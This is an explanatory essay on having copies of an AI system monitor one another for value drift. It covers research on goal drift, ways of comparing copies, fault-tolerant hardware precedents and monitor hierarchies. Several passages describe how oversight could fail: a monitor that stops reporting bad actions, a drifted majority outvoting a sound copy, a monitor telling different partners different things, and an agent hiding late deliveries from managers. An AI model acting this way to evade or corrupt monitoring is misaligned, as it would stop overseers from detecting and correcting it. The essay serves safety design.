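# Copies of an AI that monitor one another, and how collusion could defeat the check

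## Drift, copies and the idea of mutual monitoring

Mutual monitoring is a proposed safeguard for advanced AI systems. An operator runs several copies of one system and has each check the others, so that if one copy changes for the worse, the unchanged copies can stop it. The safeguard is meant for systems that keep learning after testing ends, because their good behaviour at release is weak evidence of how they will behave years later.

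Suppose a hospital chain starts two copies of an aligned AI system, meaning one that pursues the aims its makers intended, and leaves both running for years. Copy A handles purchasing and copy B handles staff rotas. Each reads new material every day, keeps notes on what worked and adjusts its methods. Each also has a standing instruction to inspect the other's work, and to shut the other down or alert a person if it becomes dangerous. After four years, both differ somewhat from the system the chain started. The chain hopes that if A has gone wrong, B will not have gone wrong in the same way at the same time, and will intervene.

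A *copy*, or replica, is an instance of an AI system started from the same stored weights as another instance. (The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the system responds to input.) Copies are identical at the start but may later differ because of what they learn or read. A *monitor* is a system whose task is to check another system and report or stop dangerous behaviour. In the hospital case, each copy is the other's monitor. *Drift* is a change in a system's goals or conduct away from what its makers intended, which arises while the system runs, learns or is copied. Much drift would be harmless, such as B's messages to the nurses becoming curt. *Hazardous drift* is drift large enough that the system would do serious harm if nobody stopped it.

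### Three kinds of change

A running system can depart from its makers' intentions because its data decay, because it learns, or because it had a fault all along. How useful copies are as monitors differs in each case.

Data decay is the easiest problem to deal with. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) asked whether institutions run by AI could hold to the same values for millions of years, and they regard small hardware errors as an almost negligible obstacle. The basic remedy is to keep several copies of each file and take the majority value for each bit. If there are three copies and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance, *p*, of flipping between checks, an error survives only when at least two copies of the same bit flip. The probability of that is about 3*p*², or three in a trillion, and it falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Computation can be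 protected in much the same way if several machines perform each step and the most common output is used in the next. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is reasonable for stray bit flips but not for a meteor that hits the whole building, so the copies should also be kept in different places.

This repair works because the files are supposed to be identical, whereas A and B have done different work for four years and should have diverged. A bit-by-bit comparison would find a great many differences between them, nearly all reflecting things the hospitals wanted the copies to learn.

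Error correction cannot prevent change through learning. It ensures that data stay intact and programs run as written, but a learning program that runs exactly as written may still become something its makers would not have wanted. Human values seem to be a mix of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, rather than goals stored separately from everything else a person knows, where new facts would not affect them. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if AI systems resemble humans in this respect, nobody can be confident that new experience would never shift their values. They add that a goal depends on the concepts used to state it. If A has orders to keep essential supplies in stock, and two years of tight budgets narrow what it counts as essential, its goal has changed even though no one edited it.

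An experiment on present-day systems shows something like this happening with the weights held fixed. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser. Their agents distilled short notes from finished tasks, all of them harmless, and looked up relevant notes when a new task arrived. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests from BrowserART, a set of tests for browser agents. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the requests without notes and 51% with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 17% to 22%. When the researchers padded the instructions to the same length without adding notes, the rates were 38% and 17%, so the increases came from the content of the notes rather than the longer input. Zhao and colleagues suggest that because notes on completed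 tasks mostly describe how to get things done, and hardly ever when to refuse, an agent that relies on them becomes more inclined to act.

Learning that does alter the weights can have a similar effect. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the safety of models before and after training on self-generated data, and found a decline in every model.

A flaw that was present when the copies were made is not drift. If training left the hospital system with a tendency to hide its mistakes, A, B and the stored original have all had that tendency from the start, so comparing them reveals no change. *AGI and Lock-in* covers in separate chapters whether designers can build an aligned system and whether such a system stays aligned. Its proposals about resets, supervision and testing address the second problem, and so assume that the system was aligned to begin with.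 Mutual monitoring relies on the same assumption, because it can at best keep a system as it was at the start.

### Telling drift from learning

The hospitals wanted A to learn, so a change in A's decisions is not in itself cause for alarm. B needs a way to pick out the bad changes. Finnveden and colleagues describe three signs that an AI's values have changed as well as its knowledge.

One is plain contradiction, where the original system held a value stated so clearly that any sensible listener can see the conflict. Suppose A began with a rule never to buy medicines from an unlicensed supplier and now argues for buying from one. B can tell that something has changed without knowing anything about the medicines market.

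Another sign of drift is that an earlier version of the AI objects to a fair summary of what the current one does. Suppose A leaves late deliveries out of the weekly report because managers overreact to them, and no rule about candour was ever written down. The operator starts a fresh copy with none of A's history and accurately describes this practice to it. If the fresh copy is confident that the practice breaks a rule it never wanted broken, A has probably drifted.

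The last is dependence on things that, by the system's own standards, should not matter. The operator starts two fresh copies and gives both the same file on whether to close a small clinic. One reads the accounts first and recommends closing it, while the other reads the patients' letters first and recommends keeping it open. Both would agree that the reading order should make no difference, so at least one of the verdicts depended partly on chance.

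The list is useful because each sign suggests a test, but none of the tests is conclusive. A rule may contradict present conduct because the rule is out of date. A fresh copy may reject a summary of something it would accept after hearing the reasons. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having other AI systems search for accurate summaries that would provoke a rejection, which will presumably turn up some false alarms along with real problems. Varying the order of the evidence exposes arbitrary verdicts, but if the evidence pushes every copy in the same bad direction, they will all agree and the test will miss the problem. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the methods that suppress drift also suppress the changes of mind that come from reflection, and many people would want an AI system or an institution to be capable of those.

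In current models, reasonable changes of belief are hard to tell from drift. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, put questions to models, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked the same questions again. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7%. Grok 4, which only read political texts, shifted by 27.2% on political questions. The study's design can't determine whether a given shift was a reasonable response to a good argument or drift, and people would disagree about which it was for many of the questions.

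In the same experiment, Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour, by giving the models tasks in which each choice of tool implied a stance. In the debates, Claude Sonnet 4's stated beliefs shifted by 24.9% and its behaviour by 40%. Under persuasion, stated beliefs moved early and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation lengthened. A monitor that only asked its partner about its beliefs would have missed part of the change.

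### Measurements of goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by giving an agent an explicit goal and counting departures from it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, introduced a design that others have since built on. A language model plays a portfolio manager at a fictional fund. Its standing instructions are either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and the available stocks force a choice between the two. Over the simulated quarters, the model receives news articles and stakeholder emails that favour the other goal but never order it to switch. Under plainly worded instructions, all four models drifted. On a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (complete drift), scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. Firmer wording reduced drift sharply, and the best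 agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word-pieces that such models read and write).

In some runs, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal for a while and then return to its original one. Agents in these runs drifted more by omission than by action. They stopped buying the wrong stocks but did not sell the ones they already held. A monitor could easily overlook such an omission because there is no bad action to detect.

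In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a later generation of models, running each condition ten times with different stocks and messages. They scored drift at each step as 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S* − *M*)/*T*, where *S* is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, *M* is the money in stocks that conflict with it and *T* is the total budget. A portfolio split 80 to 20 in favour of the goal scores 0.2. Over 30 steps of pressure, drift scores stayed at zero, apart from small fluctuations, for every model except the older GPT-4o mini.

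The drift returned when the researchers gave the newer models the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten more steps with the original goal still in force. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly carried on drifting. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered reliably, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder variant where the goal changed partway through. This matters for the hospital case because a monitor has to read its partner's record, although judging a record is a different task from continuing it. The result is also limited in scope, because the takeover runs under pressure all began from one weak model's record, and because most models recovered well in a second simulation,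 where the agent set the order of patients in an emergency-room queue.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) had an agent complete twelve coding tasks in a row, in random order, under a standing instruction to favour one value over another, while comments in the code supported the opposite. With an instruction to favour speed and comments favouring security, GPT-5 mini went from no violations at the start to violations in every run by the ninth task. The reverse arrangement produced little drift. The agents generally drifted towards values they already seemed to hold, such as security and privacy, though Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy under pressure. GPT-5 mini drifted by the definition used here, because it departed from its instructions, but many security engineers would say that its code improved. Measuring a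 departure from instructions therefore doesn't establish whether it is dangerous. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that the codebases were small and the choices somewhat contrived.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the idea of comparing copies. Its agents worked as personal assistants and could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools after each task. Each had a twin that ran on the same model but could not rewrite anything. The self-updating agents produced unsafe results in 316 of 720 tests and the twins in none, but the researchers had searched for tests that would show this contrast. Across all the candidate tests the search produced, the self-updating agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (about 32%) and the twins in 833 (about 24%). Even this comparison probably overstates the effect, since the search was designed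 to find it, but it suggests that unprompted self-revision makes agents less safe on balance. The updated agent failed and the unchanged twin did not on 514 of the candidates, while the reverse happened on 242, so an unchanged copy is useful for comparison but is quite often the one that is wrong.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of keeping software minds loyal by copying them is older than today's language models. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) sets it out for whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that would reproduce the behaviour of particular human brains closely enough to do human work. The procedure starts from a saved emulation with known motives, which any copy will share at first. The operators test copies exhaustively, place them in staged situations and inspect their software until they have a clear picture of the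 copies' loyalties. Copies at work might still acquire different values through different experiences, so each consents to deletion after a limited time, before drift can build up, and a fresh copy of the same saved state takes over.

Later in the same paper, a passage on treaties introduces monitoring. Two states that distrust each other, each run by copies of a different emulation, could send out joint inspection teams with members from both lineages. Every member would be able to raise the alarm independently. Messages would be short and public, to prevent codes, and the teams would regularly revert to saved states. So Shulman relies on short lives to keep copies of one mind loyal, and on mutual monitoring chiefly between minds of different origin. Monitoring has to achieve more in the hospital example, because A and B come from the same original and live for years.

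The economist Robin Hanson replied on his blog Overcoming Bias, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, with objections that also apply to AI systems. Values may not separate easily from the rest of a large mind. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may diverge, and finding and removing the divergence could take a lot of resources. Short-lived copies of a single saved state also lose much of what long-lived copies would have discovered, because there may be no easy way to merge what many specialised copies have learned into one mind. This last objection explains why anyone would run A and B for four years, since daily resets would keep them loyal but erase everything they had learned about suppliers and rotas.

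*AGI and Lock-in*, which Shulman co-wrote thirteen years after the emulation paper, adapts the scheme to AI and tries to limit that loss. Systems whose work needs little background are often reset to a tested state, while those that need years of experience keep that experience and are supervised by copies that have seen less. AI systems test copies of themselves to learn where they fail. Where drift is random, many copies with slightly different histories judge a question separately and the majority decides. A tester who studies the material that corrupted its subject may be corrupted too, but the paper argues that a few unaffected testers would be enough to raise the alarm and have every system reset. Shulman and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. They assume, however, that the institution already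 has aligned systems, faces no pressing competition and can work slowly, which is not true of a hospital chain or an AI company.

Adding more copies, and monitors for the monitors, might make missed failures even rarer. That depends on whether each copy can notice harmful changes in its partner and will report them. The hospitals wanted both A and B to change, so B might not be able to tell when A has changed for the worse. Even if B can tell, it might have some reason not to report A.

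## How two copies can check each other

Whether B can notice a change in A depends on what B examines. The operator could have the copies compare their stored weights, their outputs on the same task, their answers to a fixed list of test questions, or their internal activity while they work. Methods that work for ordinary computers may be of little use for copies that have spent four years learning.

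### What to compare

The easiest check is to confirm that A still has the weights it started with. A program can reduce the weights file to a short digital fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file does. This catches corrupted data, tampering and unauthorised retraining. It misses anything A has written in its notes, and notes alone were enough to make the agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiment less safe. It is also useless if the copies learn by adjusting their weights, because the fingerprint then changes during normal operation.

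Comparing outputs tests behavior more directly, but even identical copies often produce different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this to server load. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order affects the total: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. These differences occasionally change which token the model ranks first. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two runs rarely differ at any given token while their text so far is the same, but after the first mismatch they drift apart because each continues from different text.

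*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one input, with no deliberate randomness, gave 80 different outputs. Its own method avoids this problem by having a trusted copy read the text the system under test has produced and work out, at each token, what it would have written next, so an early mismatch cannot spread. Both systems use the same random numbers. For each candidate token *i*, the trusted copy computes *z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ, where *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score for that token, *T* sets how much randomness to allow and *g*ᵢ is the shared random number. It would choose the token with the highest *z*. The discrepancy is that highest *z* minus the *z* of the token that actually appeared, which is zero when the two agree. The checker averages the discrepancy over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set from runs on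 trusted hardware. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to recognise, almost without error, a model whose weights had only four bits of precision each.

Whether comparing A's output with a trusted copy's would catch drift in A depends on what the trusted copy reads. If the copy gets A's notes along with the task, it will write much the same text as A, and A will pass even if the notes have corrupted its judgement. If the copy doesn't get the notes, the comparison shows how much they affect A's output, but most of the differences will come from useful things A has learned.

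Comparing the copies' decisions instead of their wording also helps. *DriftGuard* (2026) extracts an agent's next action and compares the choice of tool, the details given to the tool and the arrangement of the steps. Two copies that order the same gloves from the same supplier then count as agreeing, however differently they explain themselves. *DriftGuard* separately assesses whether a changed action affects security or the success of the task, because many changed actions affect neither.

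Test questions allow comparison over time as well as between copies. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a project that queried commercially hosted models every hour and compared the probabilities behind their answers in each day's 24 samples with those from the next day. It found 37 suspected changes across seven providers. The paper reports replies from two of the providers, and neither would share details. Comparing one day with the next works well for sudden changes, such as a company swapping in a different model, but would probably miss slow drift, because each day would closely resemble the day before. To catch drift, the hospital chain would have to compare A's answers with those it gave at the start.

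The choice of questions also matters. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes asking an agent what it is committed to, then scoring what it does in a given case. This would expose the kind of gap between belief and behaviour that Geng and colleagues measured. The proposal counts a difference as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same agent. That is a sensible minimum, but it removes only random differences, not those due to learning. A test may also fail to reproduce the conditions that matter. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that some inputs, such as very long histories, take a lot of resources to simulate, and that a system able to recognise them could behave badly only when it receives them. A's four years of purchasing are one such input.

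Internal activity gives the most information per token. Karvonen and colleagues also compressed a model's internal states into small fingerprints, and two tokens were then enough to detect the four-bit version. They point out that all such fingerprints show only that some text and some internal states belong together, so a dishonest operator could write any text, run the model over it and submit matching fingerprints. Differences in internal activity are also hard to interpret when the copies have learned different things. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests watching only the parts of a system's processing that would reveal a change of goals, so that the monitor could notice the change without reading the material that caused it. Nobody yet knows whether future systems will be transparent enough for that.

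### How often to compare

Having a second copy regenerate all of a system's output doubles the work, so an operator may prefer to check samples. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) describes a scheme in which validators pick random segments of the output and have an identical instance regenerate them. The scheme relies on both instances running the same software on the same type of chip.

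Sampling works well against faults that recur. If a fraction *f* of A's decisions are bad and B checks *n* of them at random, the chance that B sees at least one bad decision is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If one decision in 100 is bad, 300 checks give a 95% chance. If one in 10,000 is bad, the same 300 checks give a 3% chance. So sampling would probably reveal that A has begun to favour one supplier, but would almost certainly miss a single disastrous order.

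Frequent checks also make it less likely that both copies will drift hazardously before either is repaired, which would leave neither a sound standard for judging the other. Butler (2008), in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, a guide written for NASA, warns that while one fault remains undetected, a second may arrive in another component. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per month of drifting hazardously, the two drift independently, and every check finds and repairs whichever copy has drifted. With monthly checks, the chance that both drift between the same two checks at some point in a year is about 0.12%. With one check a year, it is about 1.3%, or eleven times as high.

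### When the copies disagree

Suppose copy A wants to buy saline from a new supplier, and copy B, given the same file, wants to keep the old one. If one of them has drifted, the disagreement does not show which. Bernick, Bruckert and colleagues describe the same limit in *NonStop® Advanced Architecture*, about servers that Hewlett-Packard designed for uses such as cash machines and card payments. Two servers run the same program, and a voting unit compares everything they send out. Some faults, such as an error on a server's internal connections, show which server is faulty. If the outputs differ without any such sign, the unit cannot tell which is wrong and halts both servers.

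Hewlett-Packard offered an optional tie-breaker. A server goes on "probation" for a short time if it has just restarted after a known error or has needed too many small corrections, and it loses any tie during that time. A hospital could likewise distrust whichever copy has recently processed the more unusual material, but that would be a guess based on track record and could easily be wrong. Otherwise, the operator can stop both copies, ask a third, or consult a stored original.

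#### Stopping both

*Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) described a processor that halts after any internal failure, before the effects become visible. A year later, Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* listed three requirements: the processor must halt before it passes on a wrong result, other processors must be able to tell that it has halted, and part of its storage must survive so that another can finish the job. To withstand *k* failures, his design runs the same program on *k* + 1 processors and compares them whenever they write to that storage, so withstanding one failure takes a pair. The pair detects any single fault that leads to a wrong write, but if both processors fail and request the same wrong write, it goes through. Schneider accepted that real machines can only approximate this behavior, because enough failures will disable any finite set of checks.

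When a pair shuts down, its work stops too. Butler describes the usual remedy, which is to keep a spare pair to take over. Each *self-checking pair* consists of two identical processors with the same inputs and a comparator that blocks the output if their results differ. The arrangement needs four processors, and each shutdown discards a good processor along with the bad one. But the software that manages the spares is much simpler because it never has to work out which processor failed.

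*Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes a related design for flight computers. Each computer has a command channel, which moves a control surface such as the elevator, and a monitoring channel, which checks the command channel. The two channels have basically the same hardware but different software, so a programming error in one need not occur in the other. If their results differ significantly, whichever channel detects this disconnects the computer from the rest of the aircraft, and a standby takes over almost instantly. On the A340-600, four such computers can control pitch, and any one is sufficient. The comparison catches physical faults and many software errors, but it cannot keep a computer running when both channels depend on the same faulty part. On one A320 flight, overheating after an air-conditioning failure disabled both computers of one type, apparently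 because a batch contained a component with the wrong temperature range. Airbus also installs a second type of computer for such cases.

These designs would need changes before they suited A and B. In Schneider's design, storage survives the failure, so a replacement can carry on from where the failed processor stopped. In a learning system, the stored notes may themselves be what went wrong, and a replacement that inherits them may drift too. Menon and colleagues saw this happen when newer models continued a drifted agent's record. The hospital would therefore have to separate records, such as which orders are outstanding, from A's lessons about how to buy.

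The copies' standing instruction to shut each other down is another problem. Butler advises against letting one component switch off another, because a fault in the shutdown mechanism can remove a good component, and recommends ignoring the suspect component's outputs instead. If B has drifted, it could shut down a sound A. It would be safer to hold back the disputed order and alert a person. The hospital also needs a fallback, such as repeating last month's order, since it cannot go without saline while someone investigates.

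#### Asking a third copy

With a third copy, the operator can follow the majority. In the three-server version of the Hewlett-Packard system, the voting unit accepts the result that two servers agree on, and software stops the server that disagrees. That server can rejoin after a random error, but if the error repeats, engineers replace it.

Three purchasing copies, unlike three servers, might each give a different answer for a decent reason, leaving no majority. The third copy is also a poor judge if it has worked beside the other two for four years, because whatever changed one of them may have changed it too. Larger votes add other problems, such as faulty members that tell different partners different things.

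#### Consulting a reference copy

A *reference copy* is a stored, unchanged version of the system, started to judge whether a running copy has drifted. To settle the saline dispute, the operator checks the fingerprint of the stored weights, starts a copy with none of A's or B's notes, gives it the file and asks which choice it would accept. The reference copy is a better judge than a third long-running copy because it has had no time to drift. It can also find both choices acceptable, or neither.

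The operator has to start the second copy from the stored state, not from a tidied version of copy A's history. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined long coding sessions in which models drifted from their usual manner of helping. Condensing the session did not reliably restore that manner. The study measured manner, not goals, but its result is a reason not to assume that a summary resets a model.

A reference copy knows nothing about the last four years, so someone must brief it. If A writes the briefing, A's drift can influence the verdict. The operator can brief each copy differently, as in the test for dependence on reading order, and *AGI and Lock-in* also suggests letting some copies comment on how to brief the others. If the copies still disagree, a cautious institution can choose a safe second-best option.

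The same paper suggests a way to use reference copies without consulting them on every decision. A supervisor can check separately whether A knows what the reference copies would say and whether A is motivated to act on it. Before the saline order, B could ask A to predict the original's verdict, then compare the prediction with the reference copies' answer. A wrong prediction would show that A has lost track of its original standards. A's motivation is harder to check. If A predicts correctly and then does something else, it may have learned a fact the original lacked, or it may no longer care what the original would say.

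The unchanged reference copy's main weakness as a judge is its lack of knowledge. In tests by Das and colleagues, when only one of the two agents failed, it was the reference copy about a third of the time.

### Doing the same work or only reviewing it

In a *symmetric pair*, both copies do the same task and something compares the results. In an *asymmetric pair*, one copy works and the other only reviews its work. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends the two arrangements for different kinds of drift.

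A symmetric pair, in which both copies do the same job, is suited to catching random drift. If something A read happened to skew its purchasing decisions, a second purchasing copy with a slightly different history would probably be unaffected, and their decisions would diverge. But both copies read the same sales material and work under the same budget cuts, so these pressures may skew both copies' decisions in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal the drift.

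An asymmetric pair keeps the reviewer away from most of that pressure. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of an AI researcher that spends a long time on a topic, while copies that spend much less time on it must approve each new insight or design. Reviewing can also take less time than doing the work. Karvonen and colleagues note that a model can often read a finished text three to five times as fast as it could write it, because it processes many tokens in parallel. But the reviewer understands less. It may not know whether the new saline supplier is a good choice, but it should recognise that the hospitals are about to run out of saline. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore expects such reviewers to prevent catastrophes, not to judge the merit of every action.

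In the hospital chain, B reviews the purchasing that A does, and A reviews the staff rotas that B handles. Each sees little of the other's daily work, but neither is a fresh reviewer, because each learns from its own job. A reviewer that had no other duties and was reset every week would be less exposed than B, though it would have to relearn the background each time.

### What an alarm is worth

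Suppose the chain runs a symmetric pair on purchasing for a year and compares 10,000 decisions. The copies have learned slightly different things, so they disagree harmlessly in 2% of cases. One other decision reflects hazardous drift, and the comparison catches it. So only one of the year's 201 alarms, about 0.5%, is real, even though the comparison missed nothing and raised no alarm on 98% of the harmless decisions. If each review takes half an hour, staff spend about 100 hours to find one bad order. If the chain stopped both copies at every disagreement, it would halt purchasing more often than every other day on average.

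*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detecting a change in a model as a statistical test with two kinds of error, false alarms and misses, and a cost for each check. Reducing one error usually increases the other. Butler says engineers find detection thresholds hard to set and need extensive testing to get them right. Traverse and colleagues report that fine-tuning failure detection was also difficult at Airbus, and that monitors that report too often burden airlines.

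The chain might raise an alarm only when the two choices differ by a large sum of money. Suppose this looser threshold reduces the harmless alarms from 200 to 20 a year, but gives only an even chance of catching the drifted decision. On average, about 2.4% of alarms would then be real, so each would deserve more attention. If a review costs £40, the chain saves £7,200 a year on harmless alarms, which justifies the risk of missing the drifted order only if that order would do less than £14,400 of damage. Hazardous drift does serious harm by definition, so the tighter threshold looks better, provided that staff still read the alarms carefully after a hundred harmless ones.

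Butler describes another option, a *persistence counter*, which delays permanent shutdown until a pair has disagreed several times in a row. If harmless disagreements were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.02³, or eight in a million, and such a run would occur in the chain about once in twelve years. In practice the disagreements would cluster, because a copy that had just read new guidance on gloves might differ from its partner on the next twenty glove orders. The larger problem is that a counter set to three misses drift that shows in a single decision. Waiting is reasonable when one bad output does little damage and the fault will recur.

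The chain could instead keep the tight threshold and send every disagreement to a reference copy before alerting staff. If the reference copy were right 90% of the time, staff would see about 20 harmless alarms, as with the looser threshold, but the drifted order would have a 90% chance of reaching them instead of 50%. That accuracy is probably optimistic. In Das and colleagues' one-sided failures, the unchanged twin was at fault roughly a third of the time. If the reference copy misjudged a third of the cases, staff would still see about 67 harmless alarms and would miss the drifted order one time in three.

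## Hierarchies of monitors

Copy B can drift as easily as copy A. If the hospital chain adds a third copy, C, to watch B, then C may drift too. However many monitors it adds, either one of them will have no monitor or they will have to watch each other in a loop. A *monitoring hierarchy* is an arrangement in which monitors are monitored, in layers or in a circle. In every such design, the operator has to trust something without a further check, and the designs differ mainly in what that is.

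### Chains, circles and councils

In a chain, B checks A, C checks B, and the top has no monitor. The operator has to trust the top, which might be a manager or a reference copy that the operator starts afresh for each inspection. Even if the top is sound, the chain can fail lower down. If B stops reporting A's bad orders and C reads only B's reports, C sees the same thing it would see if A had behaved well. C therefore has to check some of A's orders itself, or the operator has to stage bad orders and see whether B reports them. Rechecking makes each layer repeat part of the work of the layers below it, and a manager at the top has time for very little of that.

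In a circle of monitors, every copy watches every other, so no copy is at the top. Suppose there are three copies, A, B and C, and a sound copy always judges the others correctly. If only A has drifted, B and C both accuse it and clear each other, so the operator replaces A, which has two accusations. If B and C have both drifted, they may accuse A and clear each other. A then has two accusations and the others have one each, so the operator replaces the only sound copy. A circle therefore relies on most of its copies being sound, and on whoever counts the accusations. It also needs many checks, six for three copies and 90 for ten.

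The members of a voting council all answer the same question instead of judging each other. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose giving several AI modules the same input and acting only on an answer that enough of them support. Either a separate component counts the votes, or the modules exchange messages and count the votes themselves. A supervisor restarts any module that the others outvote too often. They cite the Space Shuttle as a precedent. Its four synchronised flight computers could vote off one that disagreed, and a fifth, independent computer served as a backup.

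Trusting a council means trusting its majority and its vote count. In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of a car's five modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, the fifth identifies it as a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. The four are right in the example, but the car would also have driven on if the fifth had been right. If most members of a council have drifted in the same direction, the supervisor will restart the one that has not changed, because it is the odd one out. The restarted module would then catch up by copying the current state from the others, possibly including the latest model parameters. Among learning copies, that could transfer the drift as well. Because identical copies could all fail in the same way, deVadoss and Artzt recommend modules that differ in design, training data and preferably vendor, which means a hospital chain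 that followed this advice would no longer be using copies.

### Supervision by less exposed copies

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a chain that gives the most control to the systems that have learned least since their last thorough test. Human organisations usually do the reverse and promote people for experience. In the hospital chain, A would keep its four years of experience but need approval from a copy that knows only the outline of the job. The operator would reset that copy to a tested state every week or so. The chain of monitors would then end in a stored file, which cannot drift because it does not learn.

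The operator could add skills to the stored state over time. For each skill a job requires, it could search for the smallest change to a trusted system that supplies the skill, then test the changed version thoroughly. The hospital chain might find that a fresh copy needs only 30 pages of A's notes to buy saline competently, and store a copy with those 30 pages as the new starting point. This recovers some of the learning that Hanson feared resets would destroy. But the system could slowly drift, since each new starting point may differ slightly from the last, so the testers would have to compare each one with the first version as well as with its predecessor.

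Testing is easier when the tester is at least as capable as its subject, because it can then work out which details would give a test away and remove them. If the operator wants to test a stronger system, Finnveden and colleagues suggest making it only slightly stronger than the testers, and giving several testers more computing time to check each of its decisions. The operator starts with tests that use few resources, and moves to more intensive ones if the subject looks suspicious. If every copy needs to learn an important new fact, the operator can teach it to a few copies and test them before telling the rest.

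The supervisors also need a standard to judge against. Each could use its own understanding of the institution's goal, or all could defer to a central interpreter and check only that the systems below them intend to follow it. Finnveden and colleagues tentatively prefer a central interpreter for complex goals. A system that wants to follow the interpreter can ask when it is unsure, and different departments are less likely to develop slightly different values and come into conflict. But a central interpreter is a single point of failure. Their remedy is to put several interpreters at the top of the chain and have them settle their disagreements before anyone uses the result.

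Material that has corrupted A may also corrupt the testers who read it. If that happens, Finnveden and colleagues rely on a few unaffected testers to raise the alarm and trigger a general reset. To limit exposure, many testers could each examine a small part of A's internal processing, so that none sees the whole line of thought.

An alarm that any tester can raise works better here than a majority vote, because a few sound testers can trigger a reset even if many others are corrupted. A drifted tester could raise false alarms, but these only return systems to a tested state, so the hospitals lose knowledge but remain safe. Repeated false alarms would still be disruptive, and the operator might start to ignore them. The alarm also fails if the material changes every tester that reads it, or if corrupted testers can block the reset. The power to reset must therefore be held outside the group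 being tested. Finnveden and colleagues add that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems if the systems were human minds, and that AI systems might also have interests that matter morally.

### Monitors that vote on repairs

A proposal for a hierarchy of monitors with no fixed top appeared in the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post presents *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a theory that evolutionary pressure will gradually push any self-sufficient AI towards expanding itself, until Earth is uninhabitable for living things. On this view, aligning the AI at the start only delays the outcome.

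A commenter called Dakara replied that an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could guard its own values. Subsystems called "protectors" would keep the values fixed whatever the AI read or experienced. Other subsystems, called "monitors", would watch the protectors and one another, and vote on a repair whenever they detected a malfunction. Dakara concluded that a malfunction could do damage only if half the monitors were malfunctioning too, and thought this unlikely because evolution works slowly and the monitors could differ in design.

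Dakara also suggested dividing the AI into 100 parts, only one of which would learn each new thing. If that part proposed something monstrous, the other 99 would delete and replace it. This combines a vote with supervision by less exposed copies, and it has the same weakness, because the 99 must judge a proposal without knowing what prompted it. They would reject a plan to destroy humanity, but they might approve a subtly bad purchasing policy.

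Other commenters disagreed about whether more layers help. One said that many complex systems run with very low failure rates, and that backups can cancel small errors before they build up. Those who replied accepted that redundancy works well in aircraft, where the software does not keep changing, but argued that adding more controls doesn't address a factor that nobody thought to include. Their example was a Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, even though the company and its regulator both had inspection procedures and had been warned by two earlier crashes. The Boeing case shows that several layers can all miss the same missing bolts, but not that they must. The post doesn't itself prove that control must eventually fail, and leaves that proof to other work.

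Dakara's figure of one half can be checked without settling that dispute, because it is a claim about voting.

### Why three monitors cannot tolerate one liar

A majority vote works if each monitor casts one vote and everyone sees the same votes. A drifted monitor might tell one partner that it supports a repair and another that it opposes it. This is a *Byzantine fault*, in which a component may behave in any way, including sending conflicting messages to different partners. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved that coping with *f* processors with such faults takes at least 3*f* + 1 processors in total, so coping with one takes four, not the three that engineers had assumed. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which described generals who surround a city and must agree by messenger whether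 to attack, although some of them are traitors.

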